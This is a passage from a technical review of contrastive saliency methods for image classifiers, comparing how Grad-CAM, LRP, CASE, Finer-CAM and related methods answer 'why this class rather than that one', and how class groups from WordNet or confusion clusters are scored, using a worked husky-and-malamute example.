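where $S_h$ and $S_m$ are the husky and malamute logits. The result is 0.73 in the example, and it depends only on the difference between the two logits, so the cat no longer matters. If a classifier has only two classes, this is simply its softmax probability. "Why husky?" and "why husky rather than malamute?" then have the same answer, provided that we explain probabilities rather than logits.

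All four RFxG metrics use softmax probabilities, so even the test for the pointwise question "why car?" compares cars with every class that is not a car.

The taxonomy's definitions also mix the axes. Elisha and colleagues write that a class-level explanation of a husky would emphasise the fur pattern or the blue eyes, since these separate huskies from other dogs. But this explanation answers the contrastive question "why husky rather than other dogs?". An answer to "why husky?" would also include the ears and muzzle that huskies share with malamutes.

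Xie and colleagues say that research on "why A?" is essentially about locating the object that A refers to, while research on "why A but not B?" is about deciding which of the two labels fits an object. This fairly describes what many researchers have tried to do, but it does not reliably predict what a map will show. The watermark example was a faithful answer to "why horse?" that did not locate the horse. Contrastive maps can also locate objects. When Xie and colleagues contrast cello and violin with the guitars and banjo in the photograph of the instruments, the maps mark different sides of the picture. When they contrast "cello" with "violin", the map for "cello" marks the bottom of the instrument's body. Both comparisons are contrastive, so the difference comes from how fine-grained the classes are and from what is in the photograph.

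The taxonomy therefore works better as a checklist than as a pair of independent axes. A user should specify the fact, the foil (if there is one) and how broad each is. The person computing the map should also state whether it explains logits or probabilities.

### Does the taxonomy match what people ask?

Elisha and colleagues call their taxonomy "Cognitive Human Aligned" in the paper's subtitle, but they report no study with people in the paper, its appendix, or the abstract they published at AAAI, an AI conference, in March 2026. They assert that users rarely ask only "why this class?" but give no data on how often users ask anything else. Their argument for the reference-frame axis rests on Miller's review, while their support for the granularity axis is thinner and consists mostly of examples. In the appendix, they suggest that clinicians might prefer explanations at the level of an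 organ, while patients might benefit from explanations of a specific lesion. The opposite is also plausible, and only research with clinicians and patients could settle the question.

The best reply open to Elisha and colleagues is that their metrics measure faithfulness, so by Jacovi and Goldberg's standard a user study would not have validated them. They also point out that user studies are costly and often specific to one task, and they leave measures of usefulness to future work. On this reading, "human aligned" means only that the metrics start from the kinds of question that people are known to ask.

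It is a good defence of the metrics but a weaker defence of the subtitle. Removal tests cannot show whether someone looking at a husky has the second-ranked dog in mind as the foil, because that is a question about people. Researchers could find out by showing people a classifier's outputs and recording what they ask before offering them any maps.

The closest evidence comes from an experiment by Xie and colleagues with 120 students. Half were postgraduates who had worked with image classifiers, and half were first-year undergraduates with no such experience. The students saw two heat maps for a pair of labels that the classifier tends to confuse, such as "ambulance" and "police van", and had to match each map to its label. Each student worked with only one of three methods:

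| Method | Accuracy, experienced students | Accuracy, inexperienced students |
|---|---|---|
| Separate map for each class | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Earlier contrastive method | 0.57 | 0.51 |
| Xie and colleagues' contrastive method | 0.83 | 0.75 |

Random guessing would give about 0.5 accuracy, so the separate maps did not help. The earlier contrastive method was barely better than guessing, which suggests that naming a foil is not enough and that how the map uses the foil matters a great deal. The researchers restricted the images and labels to keep the study manageable, and the task required students to tell two labels apart. The experiment therefore shows that people can use a good contrastive map when they have a contrastive question, but it does not show how often they have one.

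## How is a map made for "why this class rather than that one"?

Most contrastive methods take the evidence for one class and subtract the evidence for its rivals. They differ in which rivals they subtract, how much of each, and at what stage of the calculation. A small invented classifier shows what these choices do. It uses three features of a photograph (the fur, the blue eyes and the snow), and each feature that is present adds a fixed amount to each logit:

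| Class | Fur | Eyes | Snow | Logit | Softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.60 |
| Malamute | 2 | 0 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 0.30 |
| Tabby | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.10 |

A map of the husky logit would mark the fur twice as strongly as the eyes and leave the snow blank. But the fur also adds 2 to the malamute logit, so it contributes nothing to the husky's lead over the malamute. The eyes add 1 to that lead and the snow subtracts 0.3, which leaves 0.7.

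### Why one logit is not enough

A logit map can also change when the classifier's predictions do not. Suppose we alter the classifier so that snow adds 3 more to every logit. The logits become 6, 5.3 and 4.2, but the probabilities stay the same, because adding 3 multiplies every exponential in the softmax by $e^3$ and the factor cancels. The husky logit map now marks the snow (3) more strongly than the fur (2).

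Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, state this in general form. For any function $g$ of the image $x$,

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x)+g(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)+g(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}},$$

while the gradient of every logit changes by the gradient of $g$. Whoever chooses $g$ can therefore make the logit maps show almost anything. Srinivas and Fleuret conclude that individual logits and their gradients are "meaningless on their own".

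*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the problem on VGG19, a CNN trained on ImageNet. After the alteration, maps computed from logits highlighted the upper left corner of the image for every class, while maps computed from probabilities did not change.

Ordinary training leaves much less room for this. The standard training loss raises the logit of the correct class and lowers the others, and these changes add up to zero. If the last layer is linear, plain gradient descent therefore never changes the sum of that layer's weights over all the classes. Weight decay, a common addition that shrinks all weights, moves that sum towards zero. The average of all the logits then hardly depends on the image, so the logits can't contain a large $g$. In such a network, the husky logit map roughly answers "why husky rather than the average class?". Most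 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes have no fur, so the map will still mark the fur.

Srinivas and Fleuret offer another reason why logit gradients usually look sensible. A logit can be read as a measure of how typical an image is of its class, and they suggest that training incidentally makes this measure fairly accurate. In their experiments on small photographs, gradients became more structured and explanatory when training improved the measure's accuracy, and less so when training reduced it. If they are right, a map of the husky logit partly shows what makes the photograph look like a typical husky, which may not be what made the classifier prefer "husky" to "malamute".

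### Three ways to subtract the rivals

Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, compare three ways of subtracting the rivals. Let $\phi_t$ be the logit map for the target class $t$, $\phi_s$ the logit map for a rival $s$, and $C$ the number of classes:

$$\text{mean contrast} = \phi_t - \frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{s\neq t}\phi_s$$

$$\text{max contrast} = \phi_t - \phi_{s^*}, \quad \text{where } s^* \text{ is the rival with the highest logit}$$

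$$\text{weighted contrast} = \phi_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\phi_s, \quad \text{where } \alpha_s = \frac{e^{S_s}}{\sum_{k\neq t}e^{S_k}}$$

The weights $\alpha_s$ are the probabilities that the rivals would have if the target class did not exist. With the husky gone, the malamute would have a probability of 0.75 and the tabby 0.25, so the weighted contrast for the fur is $2 - (0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 1) = 0.25$. The full results for the husky are:

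| Map | Fur | Eyes | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit only | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean contrast | 0.5 | 1 | −0.25 |
| Max contrast | 0 | 1 | −0.3 |
| Weighted contrast | 0.25 | 1 | −0.275 |

In all three contrasts, the eyes score highest and the snow counts against the husky. The fur has a small score under weighted contrast because it helps to separate the husky from the tabby, a class that max contrast leaves out. If snow added 3 more to every logit, none of the three would change, because the weights on the rivals sum to 1 and any amount added equally to all the logits cancels.

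If the user names a foil, we can subtract the map for that class instead of the top rival's. In the example, the malamute is both the foil and the top rival, so max contrast exactly answers "why husky rather than malamute?" Weighted contrast comes closer to answering "why husky rather than anything else?"

The choice of contrast visibly changes the maps for real photographs. On a dataset of 200 bird species, Wang and Wang found that mean contrast gave almost the same maps as ordinary Grad-CAM because the maps of the 199 rivals largely cancel each other out, as we would expect if the average logit hardly depends on the image. Max contrast gave the two leading species maps that were exact negatives of each other, and it missed the third. In one photograph, the bird's head counted towards the leading species, the groove-billed ani, and also towards the third, the shiny cowbird. Only weighted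 contrast showed that it counted more towards the cowbird.

Later methods use similar subtractions. *DiffGradCAM* (2025) applies Grad-CAM to the target logit minus the mean, maximum or log-sum-exp of the other logits. Log-sum-exp is the logarithm of the sum of their exponentials, a smooth version of the maximum. Its gradient is the average of the rivals' gradients, weighted by $\alpha_s$, so this version is the same as weighted contrast. *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026) compares the target with competing classes for the same reason, to remove whatever all the logits share.

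### Maps of a probability are already contrastive

Weighted contrast also turns up in the gradient of an ordinary softmax probability. When the target's own logit $S_t$ rises slightly, its probability rises at the rate $P_t(1-P_t)$. When a rival's logit $S_s$ rises, the target's probability falls at the rate $P_tP_s$. Adding up these effects gives the gradient of the probability with respect to the pixels:

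$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\nabla S_t - \sum_{s\neq t}P_tP_s\nabla S_s.$$

The rivals' probabilities add up to $1-P_t$, so $P_s/(1-P_t)$ equals the weight $\alpha_s$. Taking out the common factor leaves

$$\nabla P_t = P_t(1-P_t)\Big[\nabla S_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s\nabla S_s\Big].$$

The bracket is the weighted contrast. The factor in front is the same for every pixel, so it changes the scale of the map but not the ranking of the pixels. In the example the factor is 0.24, which turns 0.25, 1 and −0.275 into 0.06, 0.24 and −0.066. A gradient map of the husky probability therefore subtracts the malamute's gradient, with three times the weight of the tabby's.

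Because of this equivalence, weighted contrast needs only one backward pass, from the probability, instead of a separate pass for every class. The equivalence also holds for Grad-CAM if, like Wang and Wang, we leave out the last step, which sets negative totals to zero.

The match is less exact for Integrated Gradients, because the weights change as the photograph fades in. In the example, all three logits start at 0 when the features are absent, so the malamute and the tabby have equal weight and the contrast is a mean contrast. By the end, the malamute has three times the tabby's weight, and the finished map combines all the stages in between.

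Users may not know whether their map explains the logit or the probability. Wang and Wang point out that classifiers built in PyTorch usually output logits without applying softmax. Popular explanation toolkits may therefore explain the logit even when they use a method designed for the probability, such as Integrated Gradients.

The choice of which output to explain, such as the logit or the probability, affects results, and no option is best for every method. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found that methods in the Grad-CAM family tended to do better with probabilities, and methods like Integrated Gradients with logits. Plain gradient methods varied a lot. In Wang and Wang's experiments, logit maps located the object better, while probability maps better showed what separated the classes.

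### Does the subtraction work on photographs?

In an example from Wang and Wang, a classifier gave a seabird a probability of 0.731 for "northern fulmar" and 0.221 for "black-footed albatross". Grad-CAM marked the bird for both classes. When they blurred the regions that Grad-CAM identified as evidence against the albatross, the albatross probability fell to 0.013, although it should have risen. When they chose the regions by weighted contrast instead, it rose to 0.835.

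Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated this kind of test independently. They trained VGG-16, a CNN, on the 200 bird species and selected photographs where the runner-up's probability was above 0.1. They then compared only the top two species, using the runner-up's relative probability, its share of the two species' combined probability. In the worked example, the malamute's would be 0.30 out of 0.90, or 0.33. For each photograph they computed a map for the runner-up, kept either its positive or its negative regions, and blurred the rest. They had both methods change the same number of pixels.

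| Map for the runner-up | Relative probability before blurring | Only positive regions kept | Only negative regions kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM from the logit | 0.288 | 0.461 | 0.402 |
| Grad-CAM with weighted contrast | 0.288 | 0.759 | 0.199 |

The rise to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM is less impressive because keeping the regions that should count against the runner-up also raised its relative probability, to 0.402. In both cases, blurring much of the picture probably removes evidence for the leader and brings the two species' probabilities closer together. With weighted contrast, the runner-up's relative probability differs by 0.56 between keeping the positive regions and keeping the negative ones, compared with 0.06 for ordinary Grad-CAM.

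The original figures for birds were similar. Keeping the positive regions raised the runner-up from 0.290 to 0.406 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.776 with weighted contrast. Wang and Wang also tested aircraft, food, flowers and cars, where the runner-up rose to between 0.54 and 0.67 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to between 0.80 and 0.89 with weighted contrast.

However, Eriksson and colleagues object that all these results use the class probability to judge the maps, so it seems obvious to them that a map computed from the probability will beat one computed from the logit. Another of their reproductions supports this, since each map did well on the kind of quantity it was computed from. When they nudged the pixels of ImageNet photographs in the direction given by each type of gradient, weighted and max contrast raised the target's probability and the classifier's accuracy, while the plain logit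 gradient and mean contrast raised the logit.

The objection is right if we use the test to decide which method is more faithful in general, because a logit map is meant for a different question and does worse partly for that reason. But the test still provides some evidence for weighted contrast, which could have failed because a gradient describes tiny changes to the image and blurring half a photograph is a large one. The relative probability is also the right thing to measure for someone asking "why this species rather than that one?" Srinivas and Fleuret also recommend probabilities or accuracy for removal tests, since a change in the logits may not affect the prediction. Comparing several contrastive methods on the same test would be more informative.

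However, Eriksson and colleagues could not produce heat maps that looked like Wang and Wang's, perhaps because Wang and Wang did not describe how they drew them. When they applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer, most of the maps were nonsense, with or without the contrast. Gradient rollout worked better. In a picture of pad thai and rice, it marked the noodles for one label and the rice for the other, and the contrastive version was more detailed.

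### When one class dominates

The advantage of weighted contrast shrinks when the classifier is confident. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on photographs in which the runner-up had a probability below 0.1. The leading species had a relative probability of 0.985 before blurring. Keeping only that species' positive regions gave 0.981 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.979 with weighted contrast. The two methods still differed somewhat on the negative regions (0.442 against 0.351).

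They suggest two reasons. First, the second most likely species in these photographs is often hardly more likely than the third or fourth, so the weights spread over many other species whose maps cancel out, much as in mean contrast. Second, gradients tend to be larger for classes with higher logits, by a factor of about three or four for a dominant class, so the gradients subtracted for the other classes are relatively small.

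A user can avoid the first problem by naming the foil. The difference between the husky and malamute logits is well defined even if the malamute's probability is tiny. Naming a foil is also useful after a mistake, when a developer wants to compare the wrong label with a correct label that the classifier gave almost no probability.

Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks*, use the training loss to bring in the foil. To ask "why spoonbill, rather than flamingo?", they compute the loss as if "flamingo" were the correct label and use its gradients as the weights in Grad-CAM. With $q$ as the foil, the usual loss is $-\log P_q$, and its gradient is

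$$\nabla(-\log P_q) = \sum_c P_c\nabla S_c - \nabla S_q.$$

If the classifier is nearly certain of the spoonbill, the sum is close to the spoonbill's own gradient, so the result is almost the difference between the two logits. If it is less certain, other classes also affect the map. For the husky with the malamute as foil, the formula gives about −0.1 for the fur, 0.6 for the eyes and −0.19 for the snow, while the difference between the logits gives 0, 1 and −0.3.

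In their example, the map for the spoonbill moves from the body to the neck when the flamingo is the foil. They also show that the foil matters only if it resembles the predicted class. For a photograph of a bull mastiff, most of the 999 possible foils in ImageNet produce much the same map, because the dog's face distinguishes it from a golf ball as well as from a minibus. When the foil is a boxer, a similar breed, the map highlights the snout.

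### When two classes get the same map

Before researchers worked out the connection with softmax, some had noticed that their maps hardly changed with the class. Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, tested LRP on three CNNs. For each image, they made a map for each of the three leading classes and one map for ten classes chosen at random from the top 100. All four looked almost identical. Gu and colleagues explain that the pattern depends mainly on which units of the network are active and which pixels its pooling layers select by keeping only the largest value in each small region, and that both are the same for every class.

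Contrastive LRP (CLRP) subtracts a second map from the LRP map. To explain the class "zebra", it builds a "non-zebra" map by dividing the zebra score equally among all the other classes and passing it back to the pixels. A second version instead reverses the signs of the zebra's weights in the last layer. Since both maps start from the same total score, CLRP can subtract one from the other without rescaling. It then sets negative values to zero. In photographs of zebras and elephants, LRP marked both animals for either label, while CLRP marked only the animal in question.

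The numerical results were less clear. Gu and colleagues covered a small patch at the brightest point of each map and measured how far the activation of the correct class fell:

| Network | Random patch | LRP | CLRP, equal shares | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.077 | 0.162 | 0.209 | 0.184 |
| VGG16 | 0.081 | 0.371 | 0.384 | 0.448 |

Guided backpropagation scored best on VGG16, even though it gives nearly the same map for every class. The test records only the drop for the correct class, so a patch that matters equally to every class can score as well as one that separates them. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that CLRP's maps remain similar for similar classes. CLRP can separate a zebra from an elephant, but we should not expect it to separate a husky from a malamute, because the malamute is only a small part of the "non-husky" that it compares with the husky.

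Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, turned the complaint about identical maps into a statistical test. They make one map for the leading class and one for the runner-up, select the brightest 5% of pixels in each, and calculate how many the two selections share. A method passes if the median overlap over many photographs is significantly below 50%. This is a lenient standard, since two random selections would share only about 5%. They tested four CNNs trained on ImageNet and compared Grad-CAM with several relatives and with their own method, CASE:

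| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Ablation-CAM | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Grad-CAM++ | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| LayerCAM | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Score-CAM | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| CASE | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Every method passed on DenseNet when the feature maps came from the last convolutional layer, where fewer than 20 were active on average. When Williamson and colleagues switched to the normalisation layer just after it, where nearly all were active, only CASE and Score-CAM passed. Grad-CAM's result therefore depends partly on the choice of layer.

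Failing the test does not always mean that a map is wrong. In the worked example, the fur contributes most to both the husky and the malamute logits, so faithful maps of the two logits should overlap. Only a method meant to show what separates the classes needs to pass. Passing does not show that a method is faithful, since a method that marked a different random region for each class would also pass.

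CASE itself does not simply subtract the rivals' gradients. It finds the three classes that the model most often confuses with the target, averages their gradients, and removes from the target's gradient whatever points in the same direction as this average:

$$\gamma^{\perp} = \gamma_t - \frac{\gamma_t\cdot\bar\gamma}{\lVert\bar\gamma\rVert^2}\,\bar\gamma,$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the target's gradient and $\bar\gamma$ the average for the rivals. If the malamute is the only rival, the husky's scores become about 0.04 for the fur, 1 for the eyes and −0.29 for the snow. This is almost the same as max contrast.

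But the formula depends on the direction of the rival's gradient and not on its size. Suppose we double all the malamute's contributions, to 4, 0 and 0.6. The malamute now wins with a logit of 4.6, and the fur favours it over the husky by 2. A difference of logits would give the fur a score of −2, but the formula still gives 0.04. CASE can therefore produce different maps for two classes and still be wrong about what decided between them.

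Williamson and colleagues also masked the brightest 5% of pixels and measured the drop in the predicted class's probability. CASE did about as well as Grad-CAM on all four networks. On VGG, its average drop of 0.132 was significantly smaller than those of LayerCAM (0.154) and Score-CAM (0.147). They explain that removing the regions that distinguish a class does not necessarily lower its probability the most. This is plausible if hiding fur that dog breeds share makes it harder for the classifier to recognize any dog, so that probability shifts to unrelated classes.

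### How much of the rival to subtract

*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose how much of the rival class's score to subtract. It applies Grad-CAM to $S_t - \gamma S_d$, where $S_t$ is the target class's score, $S_d$ is the score of a similar class, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the comparison. At $\gamma = 0$ it is ordinary Grad-CAM, which tends to cover the whole object, and higher values concentrate the map on details. For a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM marks mainly the blue body. With the grandala, another blue bird, as the rival, Finer-CAM marks the wings, whose colour differs. Finer-CAM needs no photograph of a grandala, because the classifier's weights already contain what it has learned about the species.

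Finer-CAM combines the weights for the two classes before it sets negative totals to zero. Subtracting two finished Grad-CAM maps would give a different result. Suppose the total at some position is −1 for the husky and −2 for the malamute. Both finished maps contain 0 there, so their difference is 0, even though the position favours the husky by 1. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps produced noisy pictures.

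By default, Finer-CAM sets $\gamma$ to 0.6 and averages over the three most similar classes. For the husky and the malamute alone, this strength gives scores of 0.8 for the fur, 1 for the eyes and −0.18 for the snow, so the map keeps much of the fur that the two breeds share. A strength below 1 also brings back the problem with single logits. If snow adds 3 more to every logit, Finer-CAM removes only 60% of the addition, and the snow's score rises by 1.2 although no prediction has changed. The default is a compromise between highlighting the husky and answering "why husky rather than malamute?".

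To test the maps, the team masked the 5% of pixels that were brightest in each map, then subtracted the drop in the most similar class's probability from the drop in the target class's. On a dataset of 525 bird species, the result rose from 0.174 with Grad-CAM to 0.192 with Finer-CAM. It rose from 0.101 to 0.112 on the 200-species dataset and from 0.055 to 0.060 on cars. These gains are consistent but small, at about a tenth each.

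Eriksson and colleagues' objection also applies here. Finer-CAM scored highest (0.198) when it compared the target only with the runner-up, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison directly optimises their measure. With the fourth-ranked class as the rival, it scored 0.174, no better than Grad-CAM. On the standard deletion curve, which tracks only the target's probability, Finer-CAM and Grad-CAM were nearly the same.

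### Evidence that cancels out

A contrastive score of zero can mean that a region supports both classes equally or that it supports neither. The fur scores 0 for the husky against the malamute because it adds 2 to both logits. A patch of blank sky that adds nothing to either would also score 0. A user might want to know the difference, because the classifier could easily confuse the two breeds in a photograph with a lot of shared evidence and little else.

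Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) distinguish the two cases in *Contrastive Concept Importance*, although they score concepts instead of pixels. A concept is a recurring pattern in the network's late activations, which a person can inspect in the image crops where it is strongest. They extract ten concepts for each class and use Integrated Gradients to divide the difference between the two logits among the concepts. They then split each concept's score into the concept's effect on the target's logit and its effect on the foil's. In the worked example, the fur would score 2 for the husky and 2 for the malamute, and the sky would score 0 for both.

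The classifier often confuses beagles with English foxhounds. Several important concepts raised the logits for both breeds, so their effects partly cancelled in the difference between the two. One concept extracted from beagle images even favoured the foxhound. More of the same concepts clearly favoured the beagle when it was compared with the Rhodesian ridgeback, which the classifier confuses with it less often.

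The team also removed the top two concepts from the network's activations for 202 pairs of classes. This moved the difference between the two classes' logits further in the predicted direction than removing two random concepts did. The advantage over ordinary concept importance was clearest for concepts that favoured the foil. Visser and colleagues advise some caution about the size of the scores because ten concepts cannot reproduce the network's activations exactly.

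### Evidence in the photograph and edits to it

All these methods divide up the evidence already in the photograph, whereas a counterfactual explanation looks for a change to the photograph that would make the classifier choose the foil. Prabhushankar and colleagues contrast their maps with a counterfactual method by Goyal and colleagues, which uses a second image, the distractor, to change the photograph until the classifier's prediction switches from one class to the other.

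The two approaches can point to the same place. The eyes account for the husky's lead over the malamute, and hiding them lowers the husky logit to 2, so the malamute wins with 2.3. But the classifier might also have learned that brown eyes are evidence for a malamute. An edit that paints the eyes brown could then make the malamute's lead much larger. A map of the original photograph cannot score brown eyes, because the photograph doesn't contain them. It can mark the blue eyes as evidence for the husky, but it doesn't show what should replace them.

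A counterfactual edit does not show how much each feature of the original photograph contributed to the husky's lead over the malamute. Several edits may turn the husky into a malamute, and the smallest may use a feature that contributed little to that lead. Painting over the eyes would change the prediction, and so would adding a lot of snow, though the snow in the original photograph counted only slightly against the husky. The edited picture may also not look like a real dog.

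*DiffCAM* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compares the photograph with real examples of the foil class. The paper gives the example of a student who fails a language test. The student writes as well as the average student who passed, but reads poorly. If the result is more sensitive to writing than to reading, writing will have the larger gradient, and improving it further may be the quickest way to pass. But the student obviously differs from those who passed in reading, which is what a comparison with them would show.

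DiffCAM applies this idea to the late features of a network. It finds the direction in which the photograph differs most from the examples, relative to how much the examples differ from each other, and uses that direction to weight the feature maps. It needs neither logits nor probabilities, so it also works on networks without class labels. But two classifiers with identical features and different final layers would get the same map, even if one relied on the eyes and the other on the snow. Li and colleagues found that DiffCAM was competitive with Grad-CAM and its relatives in a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The map shows how this husky differs from typical malamutes in the network's features, but finding out whether the classifier used that difference requires a test on the classifier's output.

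## How is a map made for a group of classes?

An ImageNet classifier has no output for "dog", so Grad-CAM and Integrated Gradients cannot explain that category directly. Someone must first decide which classes belong to the group and how to combine their scores into one number, the group score. After that, the methods for single classes work as before. Elisha and colleagues make both decisions differently from Xie and colleagues, and the differences can change the map.

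### Groups from WordNet

Elisha and colleagues look in WordNet for a broader concept that covers the class and at least four others. If they find none, they merge the class with neighbouring groups until the merged group has at least five classes. If there is only one category above the merged group, the group takes that category's name. Otherwise, its name is a string of the names of its parts. "Car", which has ten classes, is a natural group to ask about, but a group whose name is a string of other names may not correspond to anything a user would ask about.

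The minimum of five does not determine how broad a group should be, because a husky is also a dog, a carnivore and an animal, and all three categories are large enough. The robustness library's *Creating a custom dataset by superclassing ImageNet*, a guide for researchers who want fewer and broader labels, offers five ready-made groupings based on WordNet. Some have separate groups for cars and trucks, but one has only "vehicle", so researchers can't use it to ask "why car and not truck?". The same name can also refer to different groups. Two groupings use "cat" for the WordNet entry that a third calls "feline", while another uses "cat" for the narrower entry on domestic cats, so a lion is a cat in some groupings but not in others.

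The groups also differ greatly in size. Wen (2022), in *What can we learn from misclassified ImageNet images?*, selected ten broad categories with between 7 and 116 classes each, including 52 types of bird and 116 types of dog. Neural networks trained on these images mostly confused classes within a category, such as two types of dog, and rarely confused classes from different categories. This suggests that groups based on meaning often match what a classifier finds hard to tell apart, at least for ten categories that are easy to distinguish. It gives less reason to trust such groups for pairs like the screwdriver and the syringe.

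### Groups from what the classifier confuses

Xie and colleagues wanted groups of labels that compete for the same object, so they looked at which labels a classifier tends to rank highly together. They had also considered grouping labels whose ordinary saliency maps overlap, but could not find an overlap threshold that suited every case.

Xie and colleagues justify this by arguing that labels that often get high probabilities together are likely to be names for the same thing. If "cello" and "violin" are both plausible labels for the same instrument, both will get a high probability whenever that instrument appears. "Cello" and "acoustic guitar" will both get a high probability mainly in pictures that contain both instruments, which are less common.

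The team finds these labels by running the classifier on a large set of images, typically its training images, and recording the top labels for each one. They treat each list as a short document and each label as a word. Hierarchical latent tree analysis, a method for finding topics in text, then finds words that tend to occur in the same documents. It adds a hidden variable for each set of such words, then more variables for sets that occur together, producing a tree.

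In the tree for ResNet50, a CNN, "hare" and "wood rabbit" share a hidden variable at the lowest level. "Cello" and "violin" share another, and "acoustic guitar", "electric guitar" and "banjo" share a third. The two groups of instruments join one level up. For a new photograph, Xie and colleagues take the classifier's top labels, at most five in their experiments, and remove all the other labels from the tree. They then cut the remaining tree at the lowest level of hidden variables, and each resulting piece is called a confusion cluster.

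"Screwdriver" and "syringe" are in the same cluster. The resulting maps mark the handle as evidence for the screwdriver and the shaft as evidence for the syringe. The separate Grad-CAM maps for the two labels are almost identical.

Labels can also appear together because the objects appear together in photographs. A computer mouse doesn't look like a keyboard, but the two labels form a cluster. Xie and colleagues also found clusters for a desk and a desktop computer, and for a street sign and a traffic light. They treat each pair as one composite object with competing labels. This is reasonable for a classifier that must choose one label, but it changes what a contrastive map means. ResNet50 gave one photograph probabilities of 0.73 for "street sign" and 0.27 for "traffic light". A contrastive map of the two labels might only show where each object is.

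WordNet is the better source of groups if the user already has a category in mind. Someone who asks "why dog?" is asking about dogs, whether or not the classifier also confuses this one with a wolf. WordNet groups also stay the same from one classifier to the next. Confusion clusters may be more useful for debugging because they can reveal a rival class that the developer had not thought of. But they require running each new classifier on many images, and two classifiers may have different clusters for the same photograph.

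### Combining the scores

Xie and colleagues treat a cluster as if it were a single class. For a group $G$, they define its probability and its logit as

$$P_G = \sum_{c\in G}P_c, \qquad z_G = \log\sum_{c\in G}e^{S_c}.$$

The second formula is the log-sum-exp of the group's logits. The two definitions are consistent, because if we replaced all the dog logits with the single logit $z_G$, the softmax probability of "dog" would still be exactly $P_G$.

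Elisha and colleagues add up the class scores, $\sum_{c\in G}f_c$, but it is unclear whether these scores are probabilities or logits. When they define their metrics, $f_c$ is a softmax probability. In the appendix, where they adapt Grad-CAM to compare two classes, $f_A$ and $f_B$ are logits. They give the formulas for groups in the same appendix without specifying which they mean. The sum of the probabilities is the same $P_G$ that Xie and colleagues use, but the sum of the logits can produce a very different map.

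The three-feature classifier from the previous section shows how different they are. It gives probabilities of 0.60 for the husky, 0.30 for the malamute and 0.10 for the tabby.

A gradient map of the log-sum-exp is a weighted average of the maps for the individual classes:

$$\nabla z_G = \sum_{c\in G}\frac{P_c}{P_G}\nabla S_c.$$

The husky has a probability of 0.60 and the dog classes total 0.90, so the husky's weight is about 0.67 and the malamute's is about 0.33. The eyes score $0.67 \times 1 = 0.67$ and the snow scores $0.33 \times 0.3 = 0.10$. Summing the logits instead gives both breeds the same weight.

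| Group score for "dog" | Fur | Eyes | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of logits | 4 | 1 | 0.3 |
| Log-sum-exp of logits | 2 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Sum of probabilities | 0.09 | 0.06 | −0.009 |

The overall scale does not matter, because a map depends on how the features compare with each other. The fur scores four times as much as the eyes with summed logits, three times as much with log-sum-exp, and only one and a half times as much with summed probabilities. The sign of the snow also changes in the last row, because the probability of "dog" includes a comparison with everything that is not a dog. Its gradient is

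$$\nabla P_G = P_G(1-P_G)\big[\nabla z_G-\nabla z_{\text{rest}}\big],$$

where $z_{\text{rest}}$ is the log-sum-exp of all the classes outside the group. In the example, the rest is only the tabby. The snow adds 0.2 to the tabby's logit but only 0.10 to the dog score, so it counts slightly against "dog".

Summing logits is harder to justify when the group includes unlikely classes. Suppose we add a chihuahua class to the classifier, and the thick fur and the snow each subtract 1 from its logit. The chihuahua's logit is then −2 and its probability only 0.4%. With summed logits, the snow's score for "dog" falls from 0.3 to −0.7, so adding a very unlikely breed changes the snow from evidence for "dog" to evidence against it. With log-sum-exp, the score falls only from 0.10 to 0.09.

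"Why dog?" is normally a question about one photograph. If the group contained all 116 types of dog in Wen's dataset, equal weights would give the husky less than 1% of the weight, even in a photograph of a husky. Equal weights are arguably right for a question about dogs in general, since a feature that raises every breed's logit will score highly.

The group score therefore affects how much the choice of members matters. With log-sum-exp, a cluster of the two leading breeds and a WordNet group of 116 will give similar maps for "why dog?" if the remaining breeds have little total probability. With summed logits, the two maps could be very different.

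Broader categories can also be used in training. *Superclass-Guided Representation Disentanglement for Spurious Correlation Mitigation* (2025) splits a network's features into a relevant and an irrelevant part, with a separate classifier for each, and computes a Grad-CAM-style map from each classifier. These maps can show whether the two parts respond to different regions. But each map explains the logit of a single label, so explaining "why dog?" would still require a group score.

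### Why dog rather than cat?

To contrast two groups, we can subtract one group score from the other. With log-sum-exp, the difference has a simple meaning:

$$z_G - z_H = \log\frac{\sum_{c\in G}e^{S_c}}{\sum_{c\in H}e^{S_c}} = \log\frac{P_G}{P_H}.$$

This is the log odds of group $G$ against group $H$. In the example without the chihuahua, the dog score is 3.40 and the cat score is 1.20. Their difference, 2.20, is the logarithm of 0.90/0.10. Classes outside the two groups do not appear in the formula, so the classifier's score for trucks cannot affect the answer to "why dog rather than cat?".

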